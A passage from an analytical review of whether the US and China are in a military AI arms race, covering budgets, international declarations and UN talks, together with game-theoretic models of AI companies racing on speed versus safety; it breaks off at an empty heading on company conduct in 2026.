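The best public evidence on China comes from its military's own notices. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) lists two studies of them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024, each describing something a military office wanted and inviting suppliers to offer it. The other study examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years, or about four a day. China relies on universities and private companies as well to bring AI into its armed forces.

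These notices are better evidence than speeches or national plans, because an office that issues one means to spend money. They establish that China's military is trying to buy AI on a large scale. But they have limits as evidence of a race:

- A request shows what an office wanted, and a supplier may never deliver it.
- The most sensitive projects are probably secret and so missing from public notices.
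- A count of notices is not a sum of money, since one contract may be for a few computers and another for a fleet of drones.
- Two years of data are too few to show whether purchases are speeding up, or whether they rise after American ones do.

### Russia, Ukraine and smaller powers

Russia and Ukraine have gone further than either great power in using autonomous weapons against a capable enemy. According to Arbel and Tokson, both countries deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. These seem to be the weapons that signatories of the 2015 open letter expected within years. Arbel and Tokson see them as a preview of how competition leads armies to hand decisions to machines.

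Scharre had described the same process. But a drone that finds its own target keeps working after jamming cuts its radio link. Each army would therefore want such drones even if its enemy had none, so their spread does not prove that one side's automation caused the other's.

The United States may be as important a cause of its allies' military spending as their rivals are. The Trump administration wants allies to spend 5% of their national output on defence. The Senate draft also includes $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines and $750 million for Ukraine. Richardson's equations have no term for pressure from an ally, which would raise a middle power's military spending, including on AI, even if its rival's arms did not change.

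### Wallace's test with recent figures

Scharre's figure for fiscal 2020 was $5 billion, for AI research and development. The average yearly growth since then depends on which later figure one compares with it:

| Later figure (all are requests) | Amount | Average growth per year since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: autonomy software and shared technology | $1.2 billion | −21% |
| 2026: all autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | 18% |
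| 2027: AI research, and fitting AI into existing systems | $9.0 billion | 9% |
| 2027: AI, command networks and autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 56% |

None of these rates is reliable, because every row counts something different from the 2020 figure. The 18% in the second row, for example, mostly compares research on AI with purchases of drones. One of the few like-for-like comparisons is the Navy's request of $5.3 billion for autonomy in 2026, about 70% more than the year before. Spending on new military technologies often grows this quickly at first.

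Wallace's threshold of 10% a year after inflation applies to military spending as a whole, for which the American figures are clearer:

| Pentagon budget | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $862 billion | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion |
| Growth in total | | 17% | 44% |
| Ordinary annual budget | $848 billion | $858 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Growth in ordinary budget | | 1% | 28% |

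The total grew by about 4% a year from 2020 to 2025, roughly as fast as prices. It then rose by 17% in 2026, well above Wallace's threshold, but nearly all of the increase was one-time money from a law passed in 2025. These figures are what Congress allowed the Pentagon to commit, whereas Wallace used what states actually spent. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that almost a year after the law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the one-time money. Counting only that half would cut growth in 2026 from 17% to about 8%.

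The 2027 request would easily pass the threshold if Congress approved it, and the ordinary budget alone might too. The Senate draft provides nearly $1.1 trillion, about a quarter more than the ordinary budget for 2026. But passing the threshold would be little evidence about AI, because even without the money for AI, command networks and autonomous systems, the 2027 request would be about a third larger than the entire 2026 budget. When Scharre wrote, AI was too small a part of the budget for Wallace's test to detect. The test could now find an arms race, but mainly because of spending on munitions, ships and mineral supplies.

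An arms race also needs a second state. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget for each year from 2023 to 2025. Prices in China hardly rose in that period, so real growth was above the 4 to 5% that Wallace considered normal but below 10%. Many foreign analysts think China spends more than it announces, but the test concerns growth, and if the hidden amount were constant, total spending would have grown more slowly than the announced budget.

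Wallace's index might still indicate a race, because it exaggerates one-sided build-ups. American growth of 40% and Chinese growth of 7% would give 280 (40 × 7), compared with 100 (10 × 10) for two states that each grow by 10%. Smoothing the growth over several years, as Wallace did, would reduce the effect of a single large American budget.

By the usual reading of Wallace's definition, the United States and China were not in an arms race up to 2025. The United States may pass the threshold in 2027, but there is no evidence yet that China has passed it.

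### Whether the purchases respond to a rival

Wallace's definition also requires that rivalry cause the growth. American officials often cite China as a reason for their spending. In the 2025 briefing, one said the budget would provide what the Pentagon needed "for the China fight". Deterring China is one of the four main aims of the defence strategy behind the 2027 request, which includes $11.7 billion for American forces in the Indo-Pacific.

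But the same budget documents give many other reasons. The Pentagon wants small attack drones because of what it learned from recent wars, and the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) links the request to weapons used in the war with Iran. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the official in charge of the budget as saying that drones are "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which would be a reason to buy them whatever China did. The Senate committee cites threats from Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China to justify its draft. Shared computing centres would cost less than separate ones even for an army without rivals.

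Domestic politics also affects military budgets. In the slides for its *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), the Department of War promises hundreds of thousands of jobs and quotes President Trump's announcement that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion. He made that announcement on 7 January, more than three months before the Pentagon published its detailed request. Linda Bilmes, a budget scholar at Harvard whom Rosenberg and Rainey quote, said the number had no grounding in "actual military need". If she is right, rivalry with China may have done more to justify the total than to determine it.

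According to CSET, China's leaders believe AI will be central to future wars. A government with that belief would buy military AI even if the United States stopped expanding its own, though perhaps more slowly.

Both countries would probably be buying drones and military AI even without their rivalry, because the technology has improved and recent wars have shown what drones can do. Rivalry probably makes them buy more and sooner, but how much more is unknown without comparable figures from both sides. Officials' explanations cannot replace those figures, because naming a dangerous rival helps officials get money from a legislature.

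### Recent verdicts on the term

Scholars have continued to reach different conclusions about whether this is an arms race. Karaca (2026), in *THE MILITARY AI COMPETITION BETWEEN THE UNITED STATES AND CHINA*, a master's thesis at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, lists four conditions for an arms race:

1. The two states disagree about the balance of power between them.
2. They have a functional military relationship, so that each side's forces matter to the other.
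3. A new technology is available from which they can develop new weapons.
4. Both suddenly and continuously increase their defence spending.

Karaca finds that the United States and China meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, and concludes that they are not in an AI arms race. The figures above support this up to 2025. The thesis appeared in February 2026, two months before the Pentagon's request. Even if Congress granted the request in full, the fourth condition would be met only if China had a similar rise and both rises continued. Like Wallace's test, the condition would miss a race confined to AI.

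In a 2025 article in *Geopolitics*, Stefka Schmid and three colleagues prefer the term "innovation race". PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary from the German research group to which two of them belong, describes this as a middle ground in which states pursue innovation for national security, but also for prosperity and status. States have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely take them. The term fits American and Chinese plans well, since both mix economic and military aims. However, because it covers so many aims, it does not help much in judging whether the military part of the competition is dangerous.

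A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), instead widens the meaning of "arms race" to include three forms of competition:

| Type of arms race | What states compete over | Likely outcome, according to the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | Resources needed to make weapons, such as chips, computing power, industry and skilled people | Most closely associated with paths to war |
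| Conventional | Forces ready for use | Anything from escalation to stalemate |
| Existential | What leaders describe as the survival of the nation or regime | Can create reasons to cooperate |

The thesis finds that the competition between the United States and China fits all three types but is mainly latent. The Pentagon's request gives this some support, because its $46.0 billion for computing and $48.8 billion for critical minerals would pay for the means of making or running weapons. The idea that fear for survival can encourage cooperation also agrees with the models in which a bad enough catastrophe turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

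Under so broad a definition, almost any two large rival economies are in a latent arms race. The claim that latent races are the most likely to lead to war is also less well supported than the typology. It rests on historical case studies, and the statistical research on arms races and war measured military spending, not competition over resources.

Arbel and Tokson reject the word "race" because competition over AI has no finish line. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but armies will keep adding AI capabilities. They also argue that knowledge of AI leaks so easily that a leader's progress helps its rivals advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, after o1 had shown that the approach could succeed.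 Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

The lack of a finish line is a good argument against officials who promise to "win", but there can still be an arms race in Wallace's sense, because his definition does not require a finish line. Britain and Germany's naval race had none either. Arbel and Tokson's point that knowledge leaks matters more for policy, since a lead that lasts four months justifies much less risk than one that lasts ten years. But their evidence comes from commercial language models. They acknowledge that the United States has kept a lead in stealth aircraft for decades, because building them takes industrial capacity and skills that are hard to copy. Military AI also depends on such capacity and skills. A rival may quickly copy a targeting program, but it may take much longer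 to produce 100,000 drones that can use it, or to train officers to command them.

Much of the American government believes a race is under way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, states that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Leading members of both parties in Congress use similar language, though often about the whole economy and not only about weapons. Hegseth applied it directly to military AI. None of them offered a test of whether a race exists, and several were arguing for more spending or lighter regulation at the time. Their statements are still some evidence of a race, because if American policymakers believe they are in one, they are likely to act accordingly, whatever the spending figures show.

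### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these writers disagree about the world, and others only about how to use a word.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is military spending growing abnormally fast on both sides? | Fact | The final American budget for 2027 and better estimates for China |
| Does rivalry cause the growth? | Fact | Several years of comparable purchases by both sides |
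| Does a lead in military AI last? | Fact | Records of how quickly armies copy each other's systems |
| Does talk of a race make states compete harder? | Fact | Evidence that such talk changed a decision |
| Does competition over chips and computing count as an arms race? | Definition | An agreed use of the term |
| Must a race have a finish line? | Definition | An agreed use of the term |

Karaca and the Chicago thesis, for example, could agree on every figure and still disagree about what counts as an arms race, since one requires a surge in defence spending and the other includes competition over chips. Hegseth's disagreement with Arbel and Tokson is about substance, and it turns on how long a military lead in AI lasts. If armies keep a lead for years, speed is worth some risk, but if rivals catch up within months, the United States would gain very little by accepting imperfect alignment.

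The Chicago thesis and Arbel and Tokson also argue that calling the competition a race helps to create one. The best example so far is the strategy of January 2026, in which Hegseth based his tolerance for risk directly on the idea of a race. The evidence would be stronger if a Chinese decision could be traced to the American strategy, or if the Pentagon's testers recorded what they left out to move faster.

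## Attempts by states to agree on limits, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can force a great power into an agreement or punish it for leaving one. Collective action theory therefore predicts that states will accept limits only if they would have kept them anyway, or if each can see that its rivals keep them too. The record since 2023 largely fits this prediction. States have endorsed several sets of principles, and the United States and China have agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but neither they nor Russia have accepted a new binding limit on military AI.

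### The American declaration of 2023

On 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its ten measures cover all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Under the declaration, states should, among other things, test their systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

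Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration adds no legal obligations. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop it. One measure calls for documentation that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, meaning each state's own personnel and no outsiders. States also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. A rival can therefore check very little beyond which states have endorsed the declaration.

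The United States gave up almost nothing by proposing the declaration. A Pentagon directive already required senior reviews of most autonomous weapons, and the measure on bias came from the Pentagon's own ethical principles. The declaration could still improve practice in a country that had no such rules.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the US declaration on responsible military use of AI by 1 November 2023. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when endorsing states met and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Many were American allies, and Wang, writing in the South China Morning Post, noted China's absence. Russia, Israel and Ukraine were also missing from the early list in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, which suggests that Israel and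 Ukraine stayed out because they were using AI in wars. If so, the states that declined included some of those with the most to lose from restraint.

According to Just Security, the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. The United States gave up little by joining or by leaving. Hegseth's January 2026 order to accept the risks of imperfect alignment is hard to reconcile with the measure on testing, although that measure only requires testing to be "appropriate and rigorous", which governments can interpret loosely.

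### Three summits and a shrinking list

The Hague meeting was also the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit ended with a document that is not legally binding. The first two rows of the table below are based on *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The last total comes from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

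| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the third summit, but only 35 signed on the day. Those 35 affirmed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment. Her account supports the prediction that fewer states will agree as promises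 become more specific. But several delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe, which would have made some governments hesitate over any text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also cites uncertainty about relations with Washington.

Ukraine endorsed the 2026 document while fielding drones that can destroy targets without explicit human permission. This did not necessarily violate the document, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot, but it shows that the wording prohibits little.

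At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the fear of limiting themselves when their adversaries did not. His description fits a trust dilemma equally well. Reassurance from Russia and China would be enough to change what the Netherlands does in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

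### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A binding treaty would have to come from a different forum. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a new protocol. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

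Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the proposal as it changed:

| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
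| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told others. He reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" to the end and that the United States had helped to weaken the text. The states' failure to agree to negotiate legally binding rules is not in dispute. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the document should be binding.

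The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty would bind its members and might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would do little to reduce the fear that drives the competition, because each great power would still face rivals outside the treaty.

### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

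The United States and China, the two countries with the largest stakes, have made more progress in private meetings. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that this was the first time the two countries had made the statement about nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that China's official summary included a similar statement.

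Neither leader gave up anything he was likely to want, since a government gains little from letting software start a nuclear war and a leader has personal reasons to keep that decision. The statement also allows AI to be used to interpret radar warnings or recommend a response, and neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures. Even so, a state that believed its rival had automated retaliation might prepare its own forces to launch more quickly, so it is somewhat useful for both leaders to deny it.

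When the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS.

In September 2026, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

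The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the same week as the Geneva conference. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks out and destroys one truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

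China's published account is narrower. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military use or describe this as an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding covers far more of warfare than the 2024 statement did, but the only evidence that it is a military commitment is one American official's statement.

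UN Secretary-General António Guterres has long urged international oversight of AI that would go beyond the agreements above, but he can only ask for it. The Trump administration has objected that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security. Other governments may also have different priorities. In consultations before a 2026 UN meeting on AI, most groups ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity to use AI first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

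### Why software is harder to count than missiles

States might agree to more limits if they could check whether others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The measurement was physical, experts on both sides could repeat it, and it was minimally intrusive.

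No comparable instrument exists for autonomy. If a treaty required human approval for every drone strike, an inspector could count the drones but couldn't tell from them whether the army was complying, because the same drone can work with or without approval. If the inspector examined the software and found that it required approval, the army could install a different version that evening. Examining the software would also show a rival how to deceive it, so few armies would allow the inspection. An officer could also satisfy the rule by approving every target within a second, which would leave him little control over the strikes.

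Even with a full copy of a targeting program, an inspector might still be unable to say how it would behave in a war. Researchers are studying the internal parts of neural networks to work out what the networks compute, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

Rules about hardware are easier to check. Under a ban on placing nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed aircraft, for instance, inspectors would check whether the aircraft carrying those weapons had cockpits.

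### What confidence-building measures can do

Confidence-building measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting forces. Examples include notifying a rival of exercises, explaining how an army tests its AI and keeping an emergency channel open. Whether they work without verification depends on how easily a state with bad intentions could take part.

In the trust dilemma used earlier, state A restrains itself only if it thinks state B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose that A starts at 40%, and B then signs a declaration. A state that intends restraint would certainly sign. But signing costs nothing, so a state that intends to accelerate would sign 90% of the time. A's new estimate is

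0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 43%

and A still accelerates. Now suppose that B invites foreign observers to its weapons tests, which only half of the accelerating states would be willing to do. A's estimate rises to 57%, and A restrains itself. With these numbers, a measure succeeds if fewer than two-thirds of the states that intend to accelerate would take it. Most of the promises made since 2023 probably fail that test, since states that wanted to race could endorse them comfortably.

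An emergency channel can help even between states that distrust each other. If a software fault sends a drone across a border, both governments gain from a quick explanation that prevents retaliation. A government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident, so the caller needs to back the claim with an action the other side can see, such as grounding the rest of the fleet. The American and Chinese channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed on such steps before an incident.

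Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty or a reward, such as the shared technology in Stafford and Trager's model. Reassurance is not enough, and none of these agreements includes a penalty or a reward.

### Whether arms control is realistic

Fujimoto and Benz, who present much of the evidence on both sides, write that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They also cite three differences between AI and nuclear weapons identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead the development of AI, the technology is digital and needs less visible infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even limits on weapons that inspectors can count have lapsed. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

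But Fujimoto and Benz also think arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, and they want AI researchers to help develop ways to verify it. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals who still distrusted each other when they restricted missile defences and abolished a whole class of missiles. They agreed because some weapons made both sides less secure. Supporters of partial limits can also cite the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

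These precedents make a good case for narrow limits on things that inspectors can see or that states have their own reasons to avoid. They make a much weaker case for a general limit on military AI, where the sceptics' arguments are strongest. Human control of nuclear launch is the most promising subject for a partial limit, because a state that broke the rule would endanger itself as well as its rival. Supporters of limits still have no example of an agreement on military AI that made an armed force give up something it wanted.

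## Research on rivalry between companies and how it compares, 2019 to 2026

Unlike states, companies answer to governments that can make rules and punish violations. This should make restraint easier for companies than for great powers, but researchers have only recently begun to study whether it does. The literature that de Neufville and Baum reviewed in 2021 contained more on military races than on companies, and several of the main economic models of corporate rivalry appeared only in 2026.

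### Why markets may provide too little safety

Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but they do not seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, thought the most plausible explanation was that customers, courts and regulators together make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. The authors, who all worked at OpenAI, argued that these pressures are weaker for AI.

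A company's reputation suffers when customers learn that its products are dangerous. But few buyers can judge the safety of a neural network, whose decisions even its developers find hard to explain. Buyers may learn that a system is dangerous only after an accident, and the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product. It works best when victims can show who harmed them and the company can afford the damages. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could cover only a tenth of it, so liability gives it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have no single culprit to sue.

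Regulation can set a minimum standard that every competitor must meet, which removes the advantage of going below it. But regulators need to understand the technology to set that standard well, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

Competition makes all these gaps more serious, because time spent on testing costs more when a rival may finish first. Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make a company more likely to be careful:

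- It trusts its rivals to be careful too.
- It gains more when everyone is careful.
- It loses less by being careful alone.
- It gains less by being careless alone.
- It loses more when everyone is careless.

These correspond to the probability *p* and the four payoffs in the trust dilemma. For example, a fine for skipping tests makes carelessness less profitable, and joint safety research makes mutual care more valuable.

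Companies have sometimes policed themselves. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar purpose but a worse record. The nuclear institute may have done better because it has an agreement with a government regulator, which can impose penalties. If so, AI companies' own rules will also need a government to enforce them, and no government can enforce agreements between great powers.

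A promise by a single company is even weaker. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project fit that description.

Askell and colleagues make an argument but present no data on how AI companies behave. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that companies which enter a market later often do better because they can build on the pioneer's research.

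### When developers copy whoever is winning

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the problem with developers who copy whichever strategy has earned others the most, rather than calculating their best choice. Safe developers follow all precautions, while unsafe ones work faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. The race game that people and language models later played has much the same rules.

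Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and that the prize for finishing first is so large that other payoffs can be ignored. The prize is worth 1 per round when spread over the length of a safe race. Two safe developers share it and get 0.5 each per round. Two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time, so each gets 0.75 per round if it avoids a setback. Both would therefore be better off developing safely if the risk of a setback is above one third. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 1.5 per round if it avoids a setback, and the safe one gets nothing, so developers that copy one another end up developing safely only when the risk is above 78%.

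| Risk of a setback | What is better for both developers | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should step in only in the middle range of risk. Based on the payoffs, this range includes both basic games, a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and a trust dilemma from 67% to 78%. In the trust dilemma, two safe developers have no reason to change, but a population that learns by copying still tends to drift into unsafe work.

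If the prize is a long way off, everyday profits matter more, and so does the chance that someone exposes an unsafe developer. Han and colleagues found that developers may then be too careful, and that policy should encourage some risk-taking. That conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the developers' own average payoff. A regulator who also counted harm to the public would encourage risk much less often.

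Later papers added detail to this model. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every unsafe developer can hold back useful innovation when the race is short. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) found less need for regulation when some developers have many more connections than others. None of these papers estimated the risk of a setback for any real AI project, so a regulator could not use them to tell which row of the table applies.

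### Racing and pacing between two companies

Economists have modelled patent races since about 1980, but those models don't include a risk that the research harms everyone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) added that risk and asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither company's capability is above the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk grows with the leader's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

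A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Its own capability has the larger effect, so both companies earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both companies always go at full speed. In pacing, companies that are level with each other advance to the threshold and then move along with it. If one company is ahead, it may wait at the threshold while the other catches up.

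Their example works with the following numbers, here divided by ten so that they read as yearly rates. A year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. The companies discount future profits by 30% a year, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. For simplicity, suppose also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both companies start at the threshold, their future profits are worth the following multiples of this year's profit:

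| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing only |
| 7% | 3.7 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between these cases are at yearly risks of 5% and 10%. Profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race, compared with 5% if both pace. The extra 5 points outweigh a yearly risk below 5%, so both companies then prefer to race.

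The upper boundary concerns a company that is ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader paces, it gives up half of the 20% growth that its own progress would bring, or 10 points a year, but there is no danger until the rival catches up. Above a risk of 10%, this is worthwhile even though the rival keeps racing. In general, if the threshold moves at speed *g*, and full-speed progress raises a company's own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*, the boundaries are

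(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*

When the risk varies with distance, the paper converts it into a single equivalent rate and compares that rate with the same boundaries.

Between 5% and 10%, the companies face a trust dilemma. Both would be better off if both slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

The low-risk case may be the most worrying one for the public. A yearly risk of 3% adds up to about 26% over ten years, yet neither company wants to slow down. The companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that the companies would slow down more readily if they took that harm into account, which is what liability and regulation are supposed to make them do.

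Faster safety research also helps if it moves the threshold, because restraint then requires less sacrifice. If the threshold moved at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%, and pacing would become possible at a risk of 3%. Research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold favours racing instead. This is consistent with the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which safety research can encourage states to take more risks.

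### Why hidden capability makes restraint harder

Pacing works in this model because each company sees immediately if the other speeds up, and can respond. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. If the delay is two years, a company that secretly works at full speed gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed work before its rival finds out.

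The longest delay at which pacing can last depends on the risk. These figures follow from the paper's formula and the numbers above:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |

With a longer delay, both companies would still prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is, although racing can too under the looser definition of equilibrium that the paper uses for this case.

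In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capability often makes teams less careful, but companies that can respond to each other can also use that knowledge to keep an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside each company, such as staff of the research group METR, could shorten or remove the delay.

An earlier paper shows that visibility has a cost as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied companies that can stop only once and for all, and that suspect their rival may be reckless enough never to stop. In the version with the clearest results, both would like to stop immediately if the other did. What happens depends on how much they trust each other:

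- With little trust, they always race until disaster strikes.
- With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational companies almost never race forever.

In the moderate case, making it easier to see whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, this temptation no longer prevents an early stop.

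### More companies and larger budgets

Both of those papers focus on two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number vary. Each company in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". Tan found the same for two states.

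This agrees with Han and colleagues, who found that more developers widen the range in which regulation is necessary. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of extra teams depended on what each team knew about the others. These models give some reason to prefer fewer AI companies. However, they leave out the ordinary harms of monopoly, such as high prices, and the danger of giving a few people control over a very powerful technology.

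Limits on computing power do not always reduce risk either. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on whether the number of companies is above the critical level. When there are only a few companies, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk.

A company can also benefit from committing itself to caution if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a common rule commits all of them at once.

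### What the companies said and did in 2026

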